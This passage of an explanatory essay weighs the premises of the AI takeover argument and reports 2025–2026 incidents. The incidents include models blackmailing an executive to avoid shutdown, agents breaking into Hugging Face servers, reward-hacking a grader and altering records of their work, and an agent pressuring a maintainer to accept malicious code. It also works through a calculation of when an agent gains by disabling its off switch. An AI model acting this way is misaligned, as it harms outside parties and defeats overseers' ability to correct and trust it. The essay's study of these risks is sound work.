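- More research produces a better model only if useful ideas have not become too hard to find.

A doubling of speed without a shortage of computing power is evidence against an early bottleneck, but a shortage could still appear later. AI research also still needs people. In its review of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate that research.

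### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, reject premise 1 even if capabilities keep rising. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. Inventors must find a method, companies must build products from it, and people and organisations must adopt those products and change how they work. Each of these stages can happen only so fast. On this view, a capability is something a system can do under suitable conditions, while power is the ability to change the world, which also depends on access, money and other people's cooperation.

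Self-improvement would not remove these limits, because most of them are outside the AI system. For example, an AI system may design a drug in an afternoon, but clinical trials still take years. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), a reply to their critics, Narayanan and Kapoor give this as the reason they do not expect recursive self-improvement to lead to superintelligence.

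Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call advanced AI transformative, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they still think human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects, and they see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents write research papers, expert reviewers firmly rejected the results. They also say that AI executives who promise a century of progress in a few years and campaigners who want to stop them both assume superintelligence would overcome every obstacle.

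*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the original essay, accepts that AI will spread slowly through hospitals and other organisations where mistakes are dangerous. It argues that this slow spread does not make AI comparable to earlier technologies, because effects that are gradual at first may still be unprecedented.

The more important question for premise 1 is whether slow adoption would restrain a system that acted without permission. A hospital takes years to adopt a tool because it needs staff, contracts and approval, but an intruder needs none of these. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan accepted in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that attackers can cause harm without going through the slow process of adoption. They were writing about people who misuse AI, but a system trying to escape control would be in much the same position. Their case against premise 1 is therefore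 strong as a forecast about the economy but less convincing as a reason to think that a hostile system would stay weak. For that, they rely on a separate argument about control, which bears on premise 4.

### Premise 2: training selects behaviour

Two models that behave identically in training get identical scores, even if one has the intended goal and the other has a different goal that leads to the same behaviour. Inspecting their parameters would not reliably distinguish them either, so the difference may appear only in situations that training did not cover.

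Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) produced a simple case in a video game, described in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. It still jumped over obstacles well, so its skill had carried over to the new situation, but the intended goal had not. In training, running right had earned the same reward as seeking the coin.

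A more capable system that could tell a test from real use might do what the testers wanted only until the test was over. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists this ability as a precondition of the danger, because a system that cannot tell when it is in training cannot wait until training ends to misbehave. Further training might then make the problem harder to detect, since it would reward the system for hiding its goal as much as for changing it.

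Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, compare AI training to evolution in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, yet it produced people who use contraception. It also gave people a taste for sugar, which once led them to energy-rich food, but they later invented calorie-free sweeteners. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to give AI similarly indirect preferences, which would diverge from the developers' intentions once a system had enough power to reshape its surroundings.

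Unlike AI training, however, human evolution had no one supervising it. In *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope point out that developers can adjust every parameter of a model, choose all of its experiences and rerun the process if they dislike the result. Models also learn from human writing, which is full of human values. People often compare humanity's position to that of chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a more intelligent species. Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved, whereas humans can shape much of how they build AI.

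Premise 2 is only that present methods cannot *ensure* good goals, which could be true even if they usually produce them. The case for strict controls depends on a stronger claim, that there is a serious chance developers will release a system whose goals are wrong in a way that matters. Carlsmith estimated a 40% chance that safe systems would be much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones. To be safe in practice, a system has to behave well only in the situations it encounters, and developers can limit those. Strong training against visible power-seeking might also reduce the risk considerably. Successful deception requires a system that cares about the future, would benefit from release and escapes detection, and Carlsmith was unsure how common such systems would be.

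### Premise 3: why almost any goal might lead to resistance

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a sufficiently advanced system built only to play chess would, without special precautions, resist being switched off and try to acquire more resources. It would do this even if its designers had not given it a survival instinct, because staying on and having more computing power would help it win more games.

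The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His "orthogonality thesis" holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent system would not necessarily share human values. His "instrumental convergence thesis" holds that some intermediate aims, including survival, keeping the same goals, becoming more capable and acquiring resources, are useful for a wide range of final goals.

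Suppose, for example, that an agent's only goal is to finish translating a large archive. It has a 90% chance of success if it runs to the end, but there is a 20% chance that its owners will cancel the project and shut the agent down halfway through.

- If it leaves its off switch alone, its chance of finishing is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%.
- If it disables the switch unnoticed, its chance is 90%.
- If the owners catch it disabling the switch, they shut it down and its chance is zero.

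Let *d* be the probability that the owners catch the agent disabling the switch. Disabling it then gives a (1 − *d*) × 0.9 chance of success, which is higher than 72% whenever *d* is below 20%. Under these assumptions, the agent does better by resisting if it is less likely to be caught than it was to be switched off. The calculation does not assume that the agent fears death, and it would be the same if the agent were curing a disease or making paperclips instead of translating.

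Two changes could remove the incentive. Better monitoring would raise *d*. A different goal could also work, because an agent that wanted to finish the archive *only if its owners still wanted it finished* would gain nothing by disabling the switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues, develops a version of this idea. If a system thinks its plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to its owner, acting regardless has an expected value of zero, and so does switching itself off. Waiting for the owner, who allows the good plan and blocks the bad one, has an expected value of 5, so the system has a reason to keep the switch working. That reason disappears if the system becomes certain that it knows best, or if the owner often makes the wrong choice. The method also helps only if developers can give a system this goal, which premise 2 gives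 reason to doubt.

### The objections of Gallow and Thorstad

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested Bostrom's thesis with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). Gallow asked what a perfectly rational agent would do if its desires were unknown and effectively picked at random. Given a single choice between two outcomes, such an agent is as likely to prefer one as the other, so it has no general tendency to prefer the outcome in which it survives.

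Gallow did find that a rational agent leans towards keeping its present desires, as Bostrom had said, and towards choices that leave less to chance or keep more options open. For example, if one door leads to a single outcome and another to a choice between two, an agent with random preferences has a two-in-three chance of finding its favourite behind the second. This seems to support premise 3, since shutdown looks like the door with fewer options, but the size of the effect depends on how one counts outcomes. The world can go on in countless ways after an agent is switched off, and the agent may care a great deal about which of them happens. Gallow concluded that these tendencies support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

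David Thorstad, another philosopher, argues on the blog *Reflective Altruism* that even if power would help an agent reach its goals, it doesn't follow that the agent would pursue power, or that it would do so to a catastrophic degree. Most people would find a lot of money useful, but few rob banks. Thorstad's *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) examines attempts to supply the missing steps with mathematics. The best known, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021) by Turner, Smith and colleagues, proves that in certain simplified environments, the best strategy for most possible goals keeps options open. But the theorem concerns perfect strategies, and training produces imperfect ones. An agent can also keep its own options open without taking away anyone else's.

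Defenders of premise 3 have two good replies. First, developers train agents to finish long, difficult projects in the world rather than picking their goals at random, and money, access and time are useful for nearly all such projects. Gallow's symmetry does not hold when desires are skewed towards completing projects. Second, most people don't rob banks because they have scruples or because the police would probably catch them. A system with unintended goals might lack those scruples, and it would be less likely to be caught as it became more capable.

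In *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?*, Christian Tarsney (2025) takes a position between the two sides. Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but often not enough to predict what an agent will do, because one can't always tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. The claim is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which would serve almost any goal. Premise 3 is therefore a poor guide to weak systems, but more useful for the powerful ones described in premise 1. Today's agents, both those that behave well and those that have got past restrictions in tests, are thus limited evidence about later ones.

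### Premise 4: one attempt or many

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers normally learn from failure, but argue that AI developers will eventually lose that chance. Developers can study systems too weak to overpower humanity, but sooner or later they will run one that is strong enough. Their methods must work on that system the first time, because nobody would be left to try again after a failure. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach if it fails in flight. MIRI's *The Problem* concludes that extinction is the expected outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods.

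An AI system might also resist attempts to fix it. Carlsmith contrasts such a system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread. A misaligned system might copy itself, hide evidence or persuade people that nothing was wrong. When asked exactly how an AI would take control, people who accept this argument often compare the situation to chess. Someone playing against a far better program can be confident of losing without knowing which moves will beat them.

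In *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano says Yudkowsky conflates two claims. Developers may have to get the first critical attempt right, but it doesn't follow that they can learn nothing useful from earlier experiments and failures. A weaker system that lies to its testers or grabs computing time can teach them how such behaviour arises and which remedies work, long before any system could make its gains permanent. People can still learn from failures like the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

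Carlsmith gave considerable weight to the possibility that developers would see many "warning shots" before a serious disaster, and that even a disaster would not be final. The 2021 report defines serious power-seeking as causing more than $1 trillion in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith thought the world would still be more likely than not to avoid a permanent loss of control after damage on that scale.

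The disagreement is about whether lessons from weaker systems apply to stronger ones. They may not if systems behave dangerously only when they can succeed at it. In the archive example, an agent facing good monitors leaves its switch alone, and its owners might conclude that they have trained it to accept shutdown when it has only calculated that resistance would fail. But systems vary and make mistakes. Some will try to get away with things they can't, as human criminals do, so a world with many AI agents should produce some visible failures.

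People also need time to learn from failures, while systems are capable enough to fail in the relevant way but too weak to do lasting harm. If AI research progresses twice as fast, that period is half as long, and institutions that need years to investigate an accident and write new rules may not finish before it ends. Premise 4 is therefore much more plausible if the more alarming readings of METR's evidence are right.

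Narayanan and Kapoor reject premise 4 more directly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say the aim should be to control AI whether or not it is aligned, and that this does not seem particularly hard or dependent on scientific breakthroughs. A bank limits what each employee can do, keeps records and requires a second signature for large payments, so it does not rely on every employee being honest. It can place the same kinds of limits on its computers. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that the chess analogy applies widely, because they think there are few real tasks in which computation alone gives a machine such a decisive advantage.

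That is a strong reply to the idea that one misaligned agent could end human control by itself. The agent would still need electricity, chips and people to maintain both, and other AI systems might help detect it. But banks catch dishonest employees partly because auditors understand finance at least as well as the thief does. Human-designed controls may fail against a system that finds flaws faster than people can fix them, and companies may weaken the controls to save time or money. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their guide in September 2025, before most of the gains described above, although their argument did not assume that AI capabilities would stop improving.

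### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith estimated how likely the whole sequence was to happen by 2070. Each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened, so multiplying the probabilities gives the chance that every step happens. The right-hand column shows which premise in the list at the start of this discussion is closest to each step.

| Carlsmith's step | Probability | Running product | Nearest premise |
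|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful, planning, strategically aware systems | 65% | 65% | 1 |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 5 |
| Systems that avoid unintended power-seeking are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 20.8% | 2 |
| Some released systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 3 |
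| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 4 |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | None |

The probabilities of the steps multiply to 5.14%, which Carlsmith rounds to about 5%. In May 2022, a year after publishing the report, Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10%. Both estimates are rough. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for each step, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and Carlsmith's central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on mood.

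Evidence since 2021 bears most directly on the first two rows. Companies now sell planning agents and compete to make them more capable. Setting both rows to 100% and leaving the others unchanged would raise the product to 9.9%. The later rows might also change, because there is less time to make systems safe if they arrive in the 2020s than if they arrive in the 2060s.

Critics also dispute the method. Yudkowsky describes a "multiple stage fallacy", in which almost any conclusion looks unlikely if someone divides it into enough steps and hesitates to give any step a very high probability. Six steps at 80% each give 26%, and six at 90% give 53%. When people estimate a later step, they also find it hard to imagine that the earlier ones have really happened. By the fifth row of the table, AI systems have already done more than $1 trillion of damage despite every warning. If people were careless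 enough to let that happen, a further failure may be more likely than it seems today. Changing the fourth and fifth rows to 85% and 70% would raise the total to nearly 12%.

Soares objects that the chain treats safety as the default and assumes that disaster requires several things to go wrong. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes a similar complaint and suggests asking how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe was very unlikely. That might require developers to solve alignment, careless rivals to adopt the solution, and governments to keep order in the meantime. If there were four such requirements, each with an 80% chance of being met, the chance of meeting them all would be 41%. Someone reluctant to give extreme probabilities will therefore estimate a much larger risk by listing the steps to safety than by listing the steps to disaster.

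Rohin Shah notes in the Alignment Newsletter that the product is also a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen without following all six steps. Shah used the same steps and got 3%, later adjusted to about 4%. Shah was more optimistic than Carlsmith about remedies but thought the difference from Carlsmith's 5% was tiny compared with the uncertainty in both estimates.

Carlsmith acknowledged the biases but replied that using fewer steps also introduces bias, because a single broad question can hide how many things must happen. To check, Carlsmith reduced the argument to three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and got 4.6%. This is close to the original figure but supports it only weakly, because Carlsmith chose the new numbers after getting used to the old ones.

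## What AI agents have done without being told to

Until 2025 the evidence for premises 2 to 4 was mostly thought experiments and small demonstrations such as the coin game. Since then, researchers have seen AI agents deceive people, coerce them and break into computers, all without being told to. The first cases came from staged tests, but in 2026 agents did some of these things to real people and companies.

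### Blackmail in an invented company

In June 2025 Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments on 16 models from several developers. In the best-known experiment, the model managed email for an invented company. Messages in its inbox revealed that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. The model could send emails without approval, and nobody had told it to protect itself. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

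The researchers then tested versions of the story in which nobody planned to replace the model, and others in which the company's plans no longer conflicted with the goal it had given the model. Either the threat of replacement or the conflict over goals was enough on its own to make some models misbehave. With both removed, the blackmail stopped. The models were therefore responding to their situation, as premise 3 predicts, rather than misbehaving at random.

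Critics called the scenarios contrived. Lynch and colleagues had already acknowledged that they left the model few options besides blackmail or failure, and that they placed the compromising secret right next to the threat. A model trained on a great deal of fiction might simply have continued the story. But Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in about 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real and in under 7% of those where it wrote that it was being tested, which counts against that explanation. However, the researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so something else may explain the difference. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute criticised research on AI scheming more broadly. They compared it to the 1970s attempts to teach apes language, which had relied too heavily on anecdotes and on reading human motives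 into behaviour.

Later tests have not settled the matter. In summer 2026 Anthropic (2026) ran new simulations on models from six developers. Its researchers were looking for serious misbehaviour, so their findings show what models can do under pressure, not how often they do it. The institute, usually called AISI, tested whether two newer Claude models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, would sabotage research on AI safety. Neither attempted it spontaneously, but Mythos Preview continued sabotage already under way about twice as often as an earlier model, Opus 4.6. AISI also warned that models might behave well because they recognise a test. If so, both good and bad results in staged tests are hard to interpret.

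Anthropic cites a real incident involving an agent called MJ Rathbun, which had offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used open-source library for drawing charts. When a human maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer to force a reversal. This is a single case, but nobody had scripted the events that led to it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest known incident began when OpenAI tested its models' hacking ability on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must use a known flaw in a piece of software to extract a hidden string of characters, called a flag. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and let some agents work far longer than its customers can. In early July 2026 it launched tens of thousands of agents. It meant each one to work alone and without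 internet access, and it told them to use only the specified flaw.

Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no model had ever solved 198 of them. Stuck agents looked for other ways to pass, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another on a shared internal service. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used the resulting message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

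Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They could have submitted these flags for full marks. But some had read the published paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated grader would read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI was not using such a grader, yet they spent most of the next few days trying to fool one.

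This became a large joint project. One long-running agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed parts of them on. Agents specialised, shared tools and developed rules for pausing one another's work. Some thought that Hugging Face might store records showing how the grader worked. On 11 July one of them found a way to get data from the company's servers and told the rest. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in that period joined the attack, and about 700 took part in all.

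Many of the agents knew they were exceeding their instructions. Their chains of thought, the text a model produces while working out its next step, often described the attack as out of scope or unethical. One agent wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it would have meant manipulating a real person. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did so.

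According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They obtained working credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company. Inside OpenAI, agents read 956 stored secrets, including some belonging to its security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

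The company had several chances to notice:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and let the test continue.
- On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the shared service. Staff rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and restarted testing on 7 July.
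- On 8 July agents created a new message board and got back onto the internet.
- From 11 to 13 July they attacked Hugging Face, which then locked them out. It announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible.
- On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to investigate. It connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

OpenAI took nine days from the first break-in to realise what its agents had done. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that on 17 July the company had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's own data.

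### Why the agents did it

OpenAI blames four patterns of behaviour. The agents looked for ways to score well without doing the task as intended (reward hacking), kept going when a task looked impossible, communicated without permission, and adopted goals from one another. One agent paused after writing that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation.

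Training had encouraged some of this behaviour. OpenAI had trained the internal research model behind most of the attack to persist and to collaborate with other agents. During training, one agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI later reviewed its records and found that such probing had increased over a training run, as had the more serious forms of unauthorised communication.

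OpenAI also blames missing safeguards. Its monitoring of agents' chains of thought was not running during these tests, and the company says the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI later tested how often a model attacked outside systems during ExploitGym tasks, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and surrounding software that customers' models get. However, a hundredfold reduction applied evenly would still leave seven of 700 attackers, and a single agent had opened the way into Hugging Face for the other agents.

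The two reports differ on motive. OpenAI's summary gives the search for solutions online as a primary motive. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mostly trying to learn about the grader, since they already had the flags. Both explanations involve cheating on a test, but the second involves more planning, because the agents were attacking one organisation to learn how to deceive another. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, described less aggressive behaviour. He told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously while mapping what it could do.

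The independent investigation has important limits. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI under control. They spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment and received about 1,300 transcripts. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, so they did not examine the earlier incidents in training or the later break-in at OpenAI. They also did not study how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators said nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they noted it.

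Wijk and colleagues also had too much material to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. It produced more than a thousand pages, made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and often took on the point of view of the agents it was studying. They warn that it may have made the agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were, and they could not rule out that it had lied. The scale of the message board and the damage at Hugging Face are therefore better established than the agents' motives.

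### Takeover, negligence or normal accident

Cotra wrote afterwards, in a personal capacity, that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Cotra was comparing it with the reward hacks known six months earlier, in which a single agent might edit the tests its code had to pass, not estimating the probability of a takeover. In July more than a thousand agents had worked together for days, some had accepted losses for the group, and many had tried to falsify records of their actions. Cotra thought another jump of that size could lead agents to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company, and that they would probably be able to do so within six months. They might then compromise the company's monitoring, recruit newer models and gain influence as the company gave them more of its work. Governments and armed forces that had come to depend on those models would also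 be vulnerable.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, thinks this framing is wrong. In an interview published by the institute, Khlaaf blamed OpenAI for neglecting "very basic engineering practices" that could have prevented the incident. On this reading, talk of autonomous or rogue models suits the company because it shifts the blame and makes the product look powerful. Lawfare reported that many security specialists similarly suspected the models had not so much broken out of jail as found the keys within reach. The computer scientist Cal Newport argued that there was no rogue agent, because ExploitGym systems exist to get around restrictions and hack into servers. That is true of the skills involved, but OpenAI's instructions limited the agents to one flaw in one program, and many of them wrote that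 Hugging Face was outside their task.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident that complex, tightly connected systems will sometimes fail in ways that even excellent managers cannot prevent. The essay compares the July incident to the Morris worm of 1988, a student's experiment that spread out of control and disabled about 10% of the computers on the internet. The United States responded by founding an emergency team to coordinate repairs, and others built a wider network over the next 15 years. The essay recommends similar institutions for AI agents and opposes banning whole categories of experiment. It acknowledges that Perrow's theory can also support other conclusions, since he thought society might do better to redesign or abandon some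 technologies.

These readings overlap more than their tone suggests. OpenAI could have been careless, and its agents could also have done something new. In an essay written partly with AI, the writer Venkatesh Rao distinguishes planning for themselves, which the agents clearly did, from inventing a lasting goal of their own, which nobody has shown they did. He also points out that preventing a repeat with ordinary security measures would not prove the agents' cooperation was ordinary.

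Researchers could help decide between these readings by repeating the test in a well-secured environment and changing one thing at a time, such as whether the tasks are solvable or whether agents can see messages from others. If the attacks stopped once the tasks were solvable and the network was closed, and did not return as models improved, Khlaaf's reading would gain support. If more capable models kept finding ways out of environments that independent engineers had judged secure, her reading would look weaker. If Cotra's reading is right, agents would hide from human investigators and continue working together after their tasks end. If the "normal accident" reading is right, similar failures would occur at careful organisations as well as careless ones.

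### Incidents at AISI and Anthropic

AISI partly tested that last prediction within days. In July 2026 it was comparing two simulated computer networks by asking seven models to break into them. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the developers' filters. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs, in ten of which agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

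Most of the actions came from one Mythos 5 agent's sustained attempt to insert malicious code into a public open-source project, apparently as a way to solve its task. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several online identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but concluded that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

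The activity began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. Staff stopped every run within about an hour of the alert. As at OpenAI, some tasks had been set up wrongly and looked impossible to solve within the rules. This cannot fully explain what happened, because some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone because it assumed that well-trained models would not need the instruction.

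The agent may have thought the people were part of the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the researchers were unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real. AISI's incident report called the evidence on this point mixed and the analysis unfinished.

AISI is tightening its tests in response. Staff must now justify giving agents internet access instead of granting it by default. It is also adding checks that each task can be solved in the intended way, and monitoring that can block unauthorised actions as they happen.

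In September 2026 Anthropic described four similar incidents in its own tests. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet. All four occurred in tests built by the same outside partner. These cases are weaker evidence of misalignment, because an agent that attacks what it believes is a practice target is doing what it was asked to do. Anthropic then scanned its records for other signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious, although it relied on a Claude model to judge Claude's behaviour.

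The incidents happened at three organisations, so they are hard to blame on one company's carelessness. This favours the "normal accident" reading. Khlaaf could reply that the whole field neglects the basics. AISI left internet access open without monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and Anthropic mistakenly gave internet access to a test that was meant to be closed.

### Intended goals and learned behaviour

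These cases are strong evidence for premise 2 as worded, because present methods did not *ensure* that the agents pursued their developers' intended goals. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face could tell that it was off limits, but their ethical concerns rarely changed what they did. This suggests that teaching a model what people value is not enough, since it may know this and still act on something else that training rewarded.

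The evidence is weaker for the claim that developers will release systems whose goals are wrong in a way that matters. Nearly all of these agents were taking hacking tests with safeguards removed. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction suggests that the same models behave much better in the versions customers use. MJ Rathbun is an exception because no laboratory was testing it when it attacked the maintainer.

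### Power as a means of passing a test

Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face during its busiest hour. Most agents gave several reasons. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications closely.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
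| Solutions, or records of other agents' work | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The third row comes closest to premise 3. Two-thirds of the agents appeared to want access that they didn't need for their own task but that might be useful later. Bostrom predicted this, but his list also included survival and keeping the same goals, and the agents behaved differently on those two. Some volunteered for experiments that could wreck their own runs so that others could learn from the results, and many took up goals that other agents gave them.

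Bostrom's defenders can explain part of this. Some volunteers believed the grader would reject their work anyway, so they had little left to lose. "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational," wrote one. If the group is treated as a single agent, losing a member to gain information is a use of resources rather than suicide. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI's training had rewarded these models for collaborating. The evidence from the investigation isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

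It also found no agent that wanted power for its own sake or had a goal unconnected to the tests. At least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in altering the records of their work, and about 7% succeeded in small trials. But whenever they gave a reason, it was to fool the automated grader, and they rarely wrote about hiding from people. When Hugging Face cut off their access, some of the remaining agents waited for access to return. A system that took control from people would have to keep pursuing some aim after its assigned task was over. None of these cases shows an agent doing this, although most of the agents stopped running before anyone could see what they would do next.

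### How people regained control

People stopped the agents in every case, so none of the cases demonstrates premise 4. OpenAI ended the tests, and by 25 July it had halted all work with the internal research model. Hugging Face had shut the agents out without knowing what they were. But luck may have helped, because many agents, including those coordinating the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an unrelated process probably ended them.

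More troubling, OpenAI's first attempt at a repair did not hold. When staff rebuilt the shared service on 5 and 6 July, they erased the message board and closed the routes they knew about. Within days, agents had found another way to do what the board and the routes had allowed. These agents were running a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board existed, so cleaning up the service did not remove what the model had learned. On 19 July a different internal model found material that previous agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Agents can therefore recover from a partial correction, and even benefit from the work of agents running other models, without planning to outlast their creators.

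The incidents were the kind of visible failure that Christiano and Carlsmith expected people to learn from. OpenAI called the July incidents a "warning shot", paused some of its training and now requires agents' chains of thought to be monitored when it trains and tests its more powerful models. Staff who receive a severe alert must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These measures work best against agents that write down what they are doing, as the July agents did in great detail. Cotra worries that later agents may not, in which case there might never be another warning this clear.

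## The argument for setting limits before the danger is proved

The case for a law rests on the premises that developers will not hold back on their own (premise 5) and that governments should not wait for proof of the danger (premise 6). Competition between companies within one country already makes restraint hard, and rivalry between states makes it harder.

### The prisoner's dilemma between developers

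In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose two AI companies must each choose between slowing down for safety and racing ahead. The table ranks the results for each company from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A: 3, B: 3 | A: 1, B: 4 |
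| A races | A: 4, B: 1 | A: 2, B: 2 |

A does better by racing whether B slows down (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 1). B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both slowed down.

This ranking assumes that each company most wants to win the race. A company that expected the winner to lose control of its own system might prefer that both slow down. Swapping the 3s and 4s in the table gives an assurance game, in which a company does best by slowing down if its rival does, and by racing if its rival races. Companies in an assurance game mainly need reliable evidence that the other is slowing down. In a prisoner's dilemma, evidence isn't enough, because each company would cheat if it could get away with it, so somebody has to punish cheating.

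### Anthropic's changed commitment

Anthropic is the most informative case because it once promised to stop regardless of what its rivals did. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set out levels of capability and the safeguards each required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development if it reached a new level without adequate safeguards.

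Anthropic dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026. The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), attributes the change to a "collective action problem": if one company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company could no longer do useful safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

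Version 3.0 still commits Anthropic to delaying its most capable models in two situations:

- Anthropic is clearly ahead, with good evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It would then wait until it could argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument. It would then wait until its own precautions were at least as good as theirs.

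Premise 5 describes a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, and neither situation fits that description. One would expect these promises from a company in an assurance game, which is willing to be careful if others are.

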